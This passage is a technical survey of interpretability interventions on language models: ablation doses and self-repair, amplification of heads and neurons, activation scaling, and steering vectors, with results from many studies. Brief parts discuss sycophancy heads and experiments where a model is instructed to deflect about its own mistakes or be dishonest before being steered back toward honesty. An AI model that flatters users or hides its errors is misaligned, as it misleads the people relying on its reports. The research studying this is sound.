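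Mean ablation does better here if the dataset's mean is 10, which gives a dose of 0. But if another pair has activations of 10.6 and 10.2, replacing both with 10 gives a dose of −2 on the first prompt, because the two values are so close together. In the experiments, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from a balanced set of task prompts gives a dose near +1 when the random prompt has the same answer and near −1 when it has the opposite one. The experimenter doesn't choose the dose in any of these methods.

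### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues held the core at a series of doses and measured the contribution of later directions, most of them the output directions of single neurons. At each dose they replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where they had dosed the core in the same way, and recorded how much the gap fell. A positive contribution *E* supports the correct answer and a negative one opposes it. They propose that:

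E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is its response to the core's signal. A direction is called a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if γ is positive.

Suppose own = 1 and γ = −3. In the normal run, the direction contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it opposes the correct answer. Removing the core's signal leaves a contribution of 1, an increase of 3 that looks like a backup switching on. The second row of the table shows a hypothetical unit that does switch on.

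| Dose λ | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight (1 − 3λ) | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Switch | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary ablation study measures once before the ablation and once after. If the ablation has a dose of 0, both units go from −2 to 1, and they can be distinguished only at other doses. The law may also explain why self-repair looks noisy under resampling, since the same counterweight would contribute −2 or 4 depending on which prompt the replacement activation came from.

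A counterweight can support the answer. For example, with own = 5 and γ = −3, it contributes 2 in the normal run and 5 when the core is neutral. The account can therefore include backup name movers, which support the correct name even in the intact model.

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Of 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the repair they audited, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for general text.

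They repeated the test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, five of them known backup name movers. A copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. It lowers the score of a name that earlier heads have already promoted. Two of the other three heads had no detectable slope. The third had a curved response, which became straight once the researchers also controlled the copy-suppression head.

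### What the dose account leaves unexplained

The law holds only for λ between −1 and 1. Beyond that range the responses level off, so the formula can't predict the result of a zero ablation with a dose of −10. Even mean ablation fell outside the range on 8% of prompt pairs for one of the two name movers and on 40% for the other.

Inside the range, the evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker than the R² values suggest. Ahmad and colleagues tested the line at doses between those they had already used, where any smooth curve would do fairly well. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error at the test doses, though the curvature was small. They acknowledge that some units may have almost no response in the intact network and become active only after an ablation. Their selection method could have missed such units because it considered only directions whose weights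 promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. The main experiments also cover only one task, which has a one-word answer.

It is also unclear how much of the total repair comes from opposition that eases off. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided up the whole of it on the IOI task:

loss in the gap = contribution removed − released suppression − backup response − normalisation

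When Gupta and colleagues zero-ablated ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the network made up 0.97 of the lost logits. Released suppression, in which copy-suppression heads suppress less, supplied 0.32 of this. The backup response, which is the net change in every other surviving head and MLP block, supplied 0.51, and normalisation supplied the rest.

These figures don't refute Ahmad and colleagues, because their scheme classes a backup head with a negative slope as a counterweight, while the other scheme counts it as part of the backup response. A separate test suggests that copy-suppression heads and backup heads do differ. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads, while the rest of the network still received it. The copy-suppression heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads barely reacted. The backup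 heads therefore seem to respond to changes elsewhere in the network rather than directly to the missing signal, so a simple link between two components doesn't fully describe them.

Self-repair also depended heavily on model size. The table shows the effect of removing a similar contribution from the smallest and largest Pythia models in the study. For the last two columns, some of the later heads were held at their normal outputs so that they could not compensate.

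| Model | Contribution removed | Loss in the gap | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the small model, the gap ended up slightly larger than before, so researchers relying on ablation would have concluded that the retrieval heads did nothing useful. In the large model, most of the damage reached the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models first boost the answer too strongly and then suppress it, so there is more suppression to lift when the heads are removed. The models' training histories are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Much of the early work on self-repair used small models, so its estimates of self-repair may be too high for large ones.

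### Removing the main heads first

Ablating a backup alone can have no effect, as with the OR gate in the previous section, but there is a cheaper way to find it than testing every pair of heads. Gong and colleagues remove the known main heads as a group and then test the others one at a time. Their method, conditional co-ablation, scores each candidate head by how much its importance grows:

score = effect of ablating the head with the main heads removed − effect of ablating it with the main heads intact

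The effect is how much the model's output probabilities change. Subtracting the second term matters because a head that is important in both conditions isn't a backup.

They removed the three IOI name movers and ranked the remaining 141 heads. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary single ablation scored 0.60 and conditional co-ablation scored 0.94. The best of the other methods that used only the intact network scored 0.67. Using only importance after the removal gave at most 0.77, so most of the gain over 0.67 came from comparing importance before and after the removal.

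Gong and colleagues checked whether this happened merely because removing any three heads disturbs the network. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in output. Removing the 16 closest matches gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. When they removed the name movers and also held the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, the network lost a further 0.90 of the logit gap. Holding eight random heads instead led to a loss of 0.27, with a wide spread. The top-ranked heads therefore did much of the repair.

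The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In twelve further tests on four kinds of head, the scores agreed with a direct measurement of repair eleven times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a correct list of main heads to start from.

Gong and colleagues found that the backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and that their response grew steadily as the researchers removed one, two and then three name movers. The researchers call the backups dormant, but "partly active" fits these measurements better. The gradual increase is also closer to the dose account than to a switch.

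### When a joint ablation does less than expected

Researchers often test for backups by comparing the effect of a joint ablation with the sum of the effects of ablating each component alone. The table shows the change in the logit gap for four simple arrangements of two components.

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each add 3 independently | −3 | −3 | −6 |
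| Either A or B is enough to supply 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| A supplies 3 and B passes it on | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| A adds 3 and B subtracts 3 | −3 | +3 | 0 |

When one component backs up another, removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In the IOI circuit, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A joint effect smaller than the sum suggests that the components form a chain or oppose each other.

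Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report a case of the second kind. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy, by giving Gemma-2-9B personas that agree out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict. They ablated attention heads and measured the change in next-token probabilities. Ablating the six heads they considered most important all at once had only 17–24% of the effect they got by ablating each head separately and adding up the effects.

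Jain and colleagues conclude that these heads compensate for one another. But compensation of the IOI kind would have had the opposite result, and one pair of heads in layer 22 suggests a different explanation. For the warm persona, ablating one head alone changed the output by 0.011, but ablating both changed it by only 0.004. The second ablation seems to have partly undone the effect of the first, as it would if the heads pushed the output in opposite directions. Neither head can be acting through the other, because heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output.

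The low figure is more striking because the effect was measured with KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so two equal pushes in the same direction would have about twice the sum of their separate effects even if they did not interact. However, the result depends on the choice of heads. With the top ten instead of the top six, the joint effect was 96–148% of the sum. Even these ten heads accounted for less than 5% of the effect of removing the full layer, so they are a small part of whatever produces the behaviour.

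### Writers and cancellers

Opposing components are easier to see with a measure that can be positive or negative. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) looked for them among the heads that help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. Earlier researchers had combined the outputs of such heads into a "function vector", which can make a model perform the task without any examples. Wang's prompts showed four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as A if their sum is more than 7. The model had to label a fifth pair.

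Wang tested each head by changing the rule behind the examples, then classified heads that support the correct label as writers and heads that oppose it as cancellers. Across three Pythia models and two families of rules, there were 54 writer roles and 27 canceller roles, with some heads appearing in both families. Zero-ablating the cancellers raised accuracy on new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. Before ablation, the models were only slightly better than chance, at 55–61% on a two-way choice, so these heads may matter less in a model that does the task well.

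In Pythia-410M, on one family of rules, removing the writers lowered the logit gap by 0.25 and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, but removing both changed it by less than 0.01. Someone who ablated only the whole group would have concluded it was irrelevant. The null result also depended on the replacement value, since mean-ablating the same group lowered the gap by 0.17.

A head can be a canceller without being a counterweight. "Canceller" describes a head's contribution in the normal run, while "counterweight" describes how a contribution changes with another component's signal. A head that always subtracts 2 is a canceller with a slope of zero, and it would still subtract 2 after the writers were removed. Wang's cancellers seem closer to this type. If they subtracted less when the writers were removed, removing both groups would lower the gap noticeably more than the sum of the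 two separate effects predicts. In all six combinations, the joint effect was within 0.09 of that sum, with small differences in both directions.

The labels apply only to the task used to assign them. When Wang ablated one group of Pythia-410M's cancellers on an antonym task, the correct answer's logit fell by 1.56, so heads that hindered the correct answer on number rules were supporting it on antonyms.

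### Choosing between single, joint and graded ablation

Self-repair usually makes effects smaller, so a large drop after a single ablation is still good evidence that the behaviour depends on the component, unless the replacement value itself caused the damage. A small drop is harder to interpret, and a quick first check is to compare it with the component's direct contribution. If a head adds 0.5 to the gap but ablating it reduces the gap by only 0.05, something has probably made up the difference.

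The next step in that case is a joint ablation. Removing the main components as a group and re-ranking the others, as Gong and colleagues do, identifies possible backups. Removing both groups together then shows how much the behaviour depends on them. It also helps to sort the components by sign first and separately ablate those that support the behaviour and those that oppose it, because a joint result near zero may be the sum of two large opposing effects.

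A dose sweep tests only how later components respond as a signal weakens. Researchers need pairs of matched prompts on which the component's activation clearly differs, and several doses between +1 and −1, because two doses can't show whether the response is linear or abrupt. Without a full sweep, they can still calculate the dose of an ordinary ablation from the activations on each pair. If many of these doses are far outside the range from +1 to −1, the ablation has inserted a strong new signal, and another replacement value would be safer.

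A null result says nothing about a component's importance if:

- the component was inactive on the test prompts, or the replacement was close to its normal value (a dose near +1);
- researchers ablated it alone and haven't looked for backups;
- it belongs to a group that they ablated only as a whole, without checking for opposing effects.

Holding suspected backups at their normal outputs during the ablation makes a null result more informative. If the gap still doesn't change, those backups weren't masking an effect, and the ablated component may correlate with the behaviour without causing it. Holding every later component fixed would also block any influence the ablated component has through them. Even holding only some components can have side effects. In Pythia-12B, ablating heads while holding backups and suppressors reduced the gap by 1.02, more than the 0.85 the ablated heads had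 contributed.

These cautions matter most when the goal is to explain how a network works. For someone who only wants to suppress a behaviour, a null result shows that the ablation failed on the prompts tested, whatever the reason.

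## Amplification: multiplying what a component already writes

Amplification can strengthen a behaviour only if the component already writes a signal for it on the inputs of interest, so no factor could make component A produce the behaviour on prompt Q. The sign of the signal matters too. Amplifying a canceller head, which writes against the correct answer, should make that answer less likely.

### What researchers scale

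An attention head's output at position *i* is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to:

o = (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ)W

Here *Aᵢⱼ* is the attention weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, *vⱼ* is the vector the head computes at *j*, and *W* is the matrix that turns the sum into the head's output to the residual stream. Researchers can multiply the whole output or only part of it.

| What they scale | Operation | What changes |
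|---|---|---|
| A whole head | o → αo | everything the head writes at that position |
| One attention weight | Aᵢⱼ → αAᵢⱼ | only what the head copies from position *j* |
| Chosen attention connections | o → o₀ + α(o − o₀) | only the part of the output that depends on those connections |
| A neuron | z → αz | the neuron's whole output, as if its output weights were multiplied by α |

In the third row, *o₀* is the head's output with the chosen connections blocked. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses this version with factors from 0 to 3, where 0 blocks the connections.

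The factor can vary between prompts. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a method that computes a separate factor for each selected head at each token position, using the query vector that helps determine where the head attends. This removes the need to find one setting that suits all prompts. But the factors are always positive, so they can't reverse a head's output.

### How normalisation limits amplification

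Doubling a component's output doubles its term in the residual stream. However, the network rescales the stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP block and before the unembedding, so a component can gain influence only by reducing the influence of the rest of the stream.

Suppose a component writes (3, 0), the rest of the network writes (0, 4), and normalisation rescales the total to length one. Without amplification the sum is (3, 4), which has length 5 and becomes (0.60, 0.80). With a factor α, the two values become:

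component = 3α/√(9α² + 16)

rest = 4/√(9α² + 16)

| Factor | Sum | Component after rescaling | Rest after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | (6, 4) | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 5 | (15, 4) | 0.97 | 0.26 |

The component's value cannot exceed 1. Raising the factor from 2 to 5 brings it only a little closer to that limit, but cuts what is left of the rest by more than half. If the component makes "Mary" more likely than "John" and the rest carries the information that a name should come next, a factor of 5 strengthens the preference for "Mary" but removes most of that information.

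How soon this happens depends on the component's size relative to the stream, so the same factor can be mild for one head and destructive for another. If the rest of the network writes (0, 40) instead, a factor of 5 raises the component from 0.07 to 0.35 and lowers the rest only from 1.00 to 0.94.

Real normalisation layers also multiply each entry by a learned weight, and some subtract the mean first, but the same trade-off applies. Because of normalisation, multiplying the entire residual stream by a positive factor barely changes the next block's input. It only changes how much the existing contents count relative to what later layers add.

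### Strengthening facts against a misleading prompt

Language models often repeat a claim from the prompt even when it contradicts what they learned in training. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied this with 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small assigned a higher probability to the copied word, here "Google", than to the true answer, "Apple", in 96% of cases.

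Two attention heads accounted for almost 70% of the total effect against the copied word. Both attended mainly to "Google" in the first sentence and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple". Ablating the two heads together reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention weight from the last position to the copied word in each of these heads. They tried factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and 5 worked best. Changing only these two of the model's 33,264 attention weights raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, scaling one weight in each of three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

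The scaling happens after the softmax that makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the other weights stay the same and the total goes above one. A factor of 5 pushes any weight above 0.2 past 1, a value it never reaches on ordinary inputs.

Two teams repeated the experiment in 2025. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced the gain and also counted answers that were neither the fact nor the copied word. As the factor grew, the share of true answers rose, then fell because the model became unstable and produced other words. In GPT-2 the share peaked at a factor of 10, though a factor of 5 was nearly as good. Scaling randomly chosen heads did not produce the same pattern. We would expect this rise and fall from the normalisation example, but the team didn't test whether normalisation was the cause.

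Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads suppress the correct answer when the statement in the prompt is true. They conclude that these heads suppress copying in general rather than falsehoods in particular, so amplifying them helps only when the prompt is wrong.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found that only 5,179 of the original study's 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met its condition that the model give the true answer when nothing misleads it. The team rebuilt the dataset and still found a large effect, but its size depended on the model and on the first word of the prompt. The percentages below count only prompts that received one of the two expected answers.

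| Model | Opening word | True answers before | True answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Redefine | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-2 Small | Review | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-2 Small | Validate | 6% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Redefine | 15% | 22% |

A search of Llama 3.1 8B found no small group of heads that accounted for most of the behaviour. Amplifying the two heads that most favoured the fact was only mildly effective, and so was switching off the one head that most favoured the copied word. Either larger modern models spread this function over more heads, or the search, which measured what each head adds directly to the logits, missed the important ones.

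In GPT-2, the true answer won most of the time only for prompts about cars, computers and telecoms. Cars and computers made up over half of the original dataset, and most of those prompts are about who makes a product whose name contains the answer, such as "Microsoft Office 2007".

In one test, the second sentence was turned into a question, such as which company developed the iPhone. Before scaling, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 2,158 prompts and the copied one on 2,171. After scaling, the counts were 2,751 and 175. The success rate was 94% counting only these two answers, but 64% over all prompts, because about 1,400 prompts now received neither. Scaling removed about 2,000 copied answers but added only about 600 true ones. The logit gap would not have shown this difference, because it also grows when only the copied word's score falls.

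### Learning a factor for every location

These studies identified a few heads first and then chose a factor. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, worked in the opposite order. They attached a scalar to many locations in the network, learned all the scalars together, and then looked at which ones had moved away from zero. An activation *h* with the scalar *s* becomes:

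h → (1 + βs)h

The method multiplies an activation by 1 + β*s*, so the activation doesn't change if *s* is 0. All locations share the same β. At β = 1 the model should prefer the correct answer, and at β = −1 the wrong one. The factor can also be below 1 or negative, so the method can weaken or reverse an activation as well as amplify it.

One of their two tasks was IOI. The other gave the model a false statement, such as that the capital of Germany is Paris, and then asked for the capital. The scalars minimise a loss with three parts:

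loss = E[max(0, m − gap₊) + max(0, m + gap₋)] + λ₁ × KL + λ₂ × Σ|s|

- Effectiveness is the part in brackets. The logit gap must be at least *m* when β = 1 (gap₊) and at most −*m* when β = −1 (gap₋), and any shortfall counts as loss.
- Faithfulness is the KL term, which measures how far the scaling moves the model's predictions from the original ones. Its purpose is to protect unrelated tokens. But it covers all tokens, so it also penalises the intended change of answer.
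- Minimality is the sum of the scalars' absolute values, which pushes most of them towards zero.

"Faithfulness" here concerns side effects, not how well a circuit reproduces the full model.

For comparison, Stoehr and colleagues trained steering vectors with the same loss, adding a learned vector at each location instead of multiplying by a scalar. In GPT-2 XL, with a 19-token prompt and one location for each token at each layer, the vectors require 1,459,200 parameters, while the scalars require 912.

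The researchers trained both methods with many values of λ₁, λ₂ and *m*, compared the solutions on two criteria at a time, and kept those that no other solution beat on both. About half of the kept solutions came from each method when the criteria were effectiveness and faithfulness, but about 85% used scalars when the criteria were effectiveness and minimality. The second result is partly due to how they measured minimality. They counted parameters that differ noticeably from zero, and a single steering vector has hundreds of entries.

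With one fixed choice of settings in GPT-2 Small, steering vectors were clearly more effective on the capitals task. The scores below are the effectiveness part of the loss, with *m* = 0 and the sign reversed. A score of zero is perfect, and −1.57 means the two gaps together fell short by an average of 1.57 logits.

| Method | Training prompts | New prompts, same template | Different template |
|---|---|---|---|
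| Scalars | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Dynamic scalars | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

Each dynamic scalar depends on the activation it multiplies, through *s* = *g*·*h*/‖*h*‖, where *g* is a learned vector for each layer and type of output. Fixed scalars are tied to particular token positions, so they fail if the important word moves. Dynamic scalars can follow the word, and they also work on prompts of different lengths. But all three methods did much worse when the template changed.

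Scalars are therefore better supported as a tool for finding components than for controlling the model. A scalar can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what an activation already contains, so a large scalar suggests that the location already carries information relevant to the answer. A steering vector can insert new information almost anywhere, so its presence at a location is much weaker evidence of this.

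The experiments support this. Steering vectors trained five times on the same prompt pointed in a different direction each time, though the changes in their length were more consistent. The scalars, by contrast, formed an interpretable pattern. On one IOI prompt in GPT-2 XL, they amplified the residual stream at the correct name around layers 15 to 20 and scaled it down at the other name.

In one example, the locations also overlapped with the ones activation patching found, and using the patching scores directly as scalars was enough to switch the model's answer. The largest model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and both tasks used short artificial prompts.

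### One factor for all neurons, or one for each

Multiplying a whole group of components by a single factor is a compromise if they contribute in different amounts and with different signs. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, tested this in two models that take images as well as text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The tasks were answering questions about an image, reading text in it, captioning it, and picking the matching caption from a list.

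The researchers first looked for attention heads whose replacement lowered performance on a task. Then they ranked MLP neurons by how much less each neuron wrote towards the correct answer when those heads were replaced. Masking the top 1% of neurons lowered performance by an average of 18% in LLaVA and 22% in Qwen, compared with 1–2% for random neurons. For the scaling experiment, they used a smaller group of neurons for each task, chosen from the top-ranked neurons that the task shared with other tasks. They learned the scaling factors from 2,000 images and tested them on 3,000 others, with the model's weights frozen.

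| Scaling | Average score, LLaVA | Average score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| Doubling the identified neurons | 0.577 | 0.629 |
| Best single factor for the identified neurons | 0.587 | 0.631 |
| A learned factor for each of the same number of random neurons | 0.572 | 0.625 |
| A learned factor for each identified neuron, no KL term | 0.578 | 0.628 |
| A learned factor for each identified neuron, with KL term | 0.595 | 0.640 |

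Separate factors with the KL term gave the best result on all four tasks in both models. The random-neuron control shows that the gain depends on choosing the right neurons, not just on having more numbers to adjust. But the improvements are small. In LLaVA, accuracy on image questions rose from 65.2% to 67.3%. The best single factor gave about two-thirds of the average gain in LLaVA and about a third in Qwen.

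Without the KL term, which keeps the scaled model's predictions close to the original ones, separate factors did worse on average than the best single factor, probably because they overfitted the 2,000 training images. Separate factors are therefore worth using only with this term or a similar constraint. The experiment also does not show that amplification alone produced the gain, since a learned factor can be below 1 and weaken a neuron.

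Wang and colleagues also tried the factors on other datasets for the same tasks. The original factors raised the average score only from 0.510 to 0.515 in LLaVA and from 0.570 to 0.573 in Qwen. Relearning the factors on a fifth of the new data raised the scores to 0.526 and 0.579. The same neurons remained useful, but the best factors depended on the data.

### Weak signal or different computation

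Amplification can also help explain why a component fails to produce a behaviour. If the component does the right computation too weakly, multiplying its output should produce the behaviour, but if it computes something else, multiplication only makes that other output larger.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used this test on models that were still in training. Early on, Pythia models do worse than chance on the IOI task because they prefer the name that occurs twice. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time. In the finished model, one head strongly lowers the score of the repeated name, and replacing its output with a mean reduces the logit gap from 3.79 to 1.13. The researchers asked whether the same head was already doing this job at step 2,000, only too weakly, and multiplied its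 output:

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average logit gap | −0.753 | −0.744 | −0.720 | −0.655 | −0.535 |

Even with an amplification factor of 16, the model still scored the wrong name higher, and accuracy reached only 36.3%. In the 410-million-parameter model, the same factor narrowed the gap from −0.702 to −0.590. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the early head isn't a smaller version of the mature one.

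The scaling result alone doesn't establish this, because a head that did the right computation at a tiny fraction of its final strength could have failed the same test. At step 2,000 the head's direct effect on the repeated name's logit was −0.034, compared with −6.22 in the finished model. Multiplying that effect by 16 brings it only to about −0.54, and matching the finished model would take a factor of about 180.

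The head's attention is better evidence. At step 2,000 it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name, compared with 93% in the finished model. Multiplying a head's output can't change where the head attends, and it amplifies whatever the head copies from other positions by the same factor.

Dahiya and Blondin also copied the head's weights from the finished model into the early one, which changes both where the head attends and what it writes. The gap rose from −0.753 to +0.849, and accuracy rose to 68.7%. Across three model sizes, copying the head moved the early model's gap 35–68% of the way to the finished model's. Copying the weights of eight random heads moved it at most 11% of the way.

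Another test left the early model's weights unchanged and inserted the output that the finished head writes on the same prompt. This raised the gap by 0.583, while a similarly sized output from another head raised it by only 0.013. The early model could therefore use the right signal, but multiplying the early head's output had not supplied it.

A more decisive scaling test would include a factor large enough to raise the component's direct contribution to the level seen when the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour then appears, the component was probably too weak. If it doesn't, the component may be computing something else, or the large factor may have drowned out information the model needs. Inserting a known good output of the same size helps distinguish these explanations, because it disturbs the rest of the residual stream by a similar amount.

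It also helps to include prompts on which the model's answers should not change. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* does this while testing a range of scaling factors. Scaling the chosen connections should change how often the model links a cultural item to the associated identity, but not how often it treats identities equally on neutral topics such as cryptocurrency trading. If the neutral answers change too, the scaling has probably disturbed the model more generally.

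## Activation steering: adding or setting a direction

Unlike amplification, activation steering can work when no component writes a signal for the behaviour. The experimenter has to find a vector that carries the right signal, then decide where and how strongly to apply it.

### Building a steering vector

The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Collect examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not.
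2. Run the model on both sets and record the residual stream at a chosen layer.
3. Average each set and subtract, which gives the difference-in-means vector v = μ₊ − μ₋.
4. Choose a layer, a set of token positions and a strength β for the intervention.
5. Generate text, replacing *h* with *h* + β*v* at those positions each time the model runs.

Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two sets have in common, so the examples should differ only in the behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) builds a direction for honesty from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. Each scenario has two versions of the background instructions, identical except for a closing line that tells the model either to report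 truthfully or to deflect. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) compares 500 generated texts that express a concept such as joy with 500 that either express the opposite or come from an empty prompt. Using an empty prompt avoids having to define an opposite, but it probably cancels less, because the two sets then differ in more than the concept.

Which tokens the activations come from also matters. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied only this choice in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how often the resulting vectors produced readable text that showed the intended behaviour. The behaviours included mentioning a particular thing, such as coffee, and using many emojis. In the table, the prompt is an instruction to show the behaviour followed by a question, and the answer is a response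 that shows the behaviour.

| Source text | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Researchers often build a steering vector by averaging activations over text that already shows the behaviour. Ye and colleagues found that averaging over answers alone worked worst, and that the best source was the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer. They conclude that a good steering vector reflects what the model is about to do rather than what the text already contains. They checked this on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, which the model has finished once the answer appears. Vectors recorded just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included it.

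The activation at the last token of a prompt also carries information about the question and the chat format. Ye and colleagues removed much of this by subtracting the activation for the same final question without the instruction or worked examples. For vectors built from simple averages, the success score in Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.601 with ordinary negative examples to 0.863 with this subtraction. All of these scores are the best from a search over layers and strengths, so someone who has to choose one layer and strength in advance should expect lower scores.

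### Choosing the layer, positions and strength

Researchers usually choose which layer to steer by trying many. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, Herbster and colleagues got the best results around layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion. Adding a large multiple of the compassion vector at layers beyond 30 made the text much less coherent.

Some researchers steer every token of the prompt and the response, and others steer only the response. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) covers steering only the first few positions, or gradually reducing the steering to zero over the response.

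Strength has no natural unit. If *v* keeps its original length, as in *Steering Awareness*, then β = 1 adds exactly the difference between the two averages. How much that matters depends on the length of the residual stream, which varies between layers and models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses strength as a fraction of the stream's length:

h → h + β‖h‖d

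Here *d* is *v* rescaled to length one, so β = 0.3 always adds a vector 30% as long as the current state. This makes strengths easier to compare, but each layer still needs its own check. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the length of the added vector also scales with the length of the state, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore added vectors about 2.5 times as long at layer 24, and the text became incoherent.

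### Other sources of directions

The simplest alternative is to take the direction from the unembedding matrix. Let *w₊* and *w₋* be its vectors for the tokens *y⁺* and *y⁻*. Ignoring the final normalisation, the logit gap is (*w₊* − *w₋*)·*h*, so adding β(*w₊* − *w₋*) to *h* after the last layer raises the gap by β‖*w₊* − *w₋*‖². This method needs no examples, but the direction favours one token over another and may be largely unrelated to how the model represents a broader behaviour.

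Researchers can also learn a vector by gradient descent, adjusting its entries until the steered model gives the responses they want. A third source of vectors is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics. Researchers can add a feature's direction to the stream, or "clamp" the feature by setting its activation to a chosen value.

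### Adding a fixed amount or setting a value

Suppose that the average coordinate along *d* is −1 for inputs without the behaviour and 4 for inputs with it, so the midpoint is 1.5. Three inputs, X, Y and Z, start at −2, 1 and 5, so only Z already has a strong signal.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| Add 5 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Set to 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Set to 4 if below 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
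| Reflect across 1.5 if below 1.5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Addition preserves the differences between the inputs. Y is still 3 above X, and Z is still 4 above Y, so later layers can still use those differences. But an amount large enough for X is too much for Z, which needed no steering and ends up at 10, far above the average for inputs that show the behaviour.

Setting can't overshoot in this way, but it makes all three inputs identical along *d*. It also lowers Z from 5 to 4, which weakens a signal that was already there. Setting the coordinate to zero is directional ablation, so turning the intervention off partway through a response requires skipping the setting step.

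The last two rows of the table are methods that Herbster and colleagues propose. Both leave a token alone if its coordinate is above a boundary *b*, which they take from a classifier trained to separate the two sets of examples. Below the boundary, one method sets the coordinate to a target near the average for the desired behaviour. The other reflects it:

h → h + 2α(b − h·d)d

With α = 1, a token far below the boundary moves a long way and a token just below it hardly moves.

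Herbster and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest or dismissive and then steered it towards honesty or compassion. Fixed addition and the two selective methods restored the desired behaviour to a similar degree, with scores of about 62–77 out of 100 for honesty and 71–78 for compassion. However, fixed addition worked well only in a narrow range of layers and strengths. It also made the model repeat itself more in long conversations and damaged its general abilities more.

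The selective methods depend on where ordinary text falls relative to the boundary. In Llama, many tokens from neutral questions were near or below the honesty boundary, so the setting method changed them too and lowered the model's general performance. Reflection did less damage, probably because it moves tokens near the boundary only slightly. Unlike fixed addition, both methods skip some tokens and vary how far they move the rest. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes, so it is better evidence for selective steering than for setting itself.

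### Strength that follows the token

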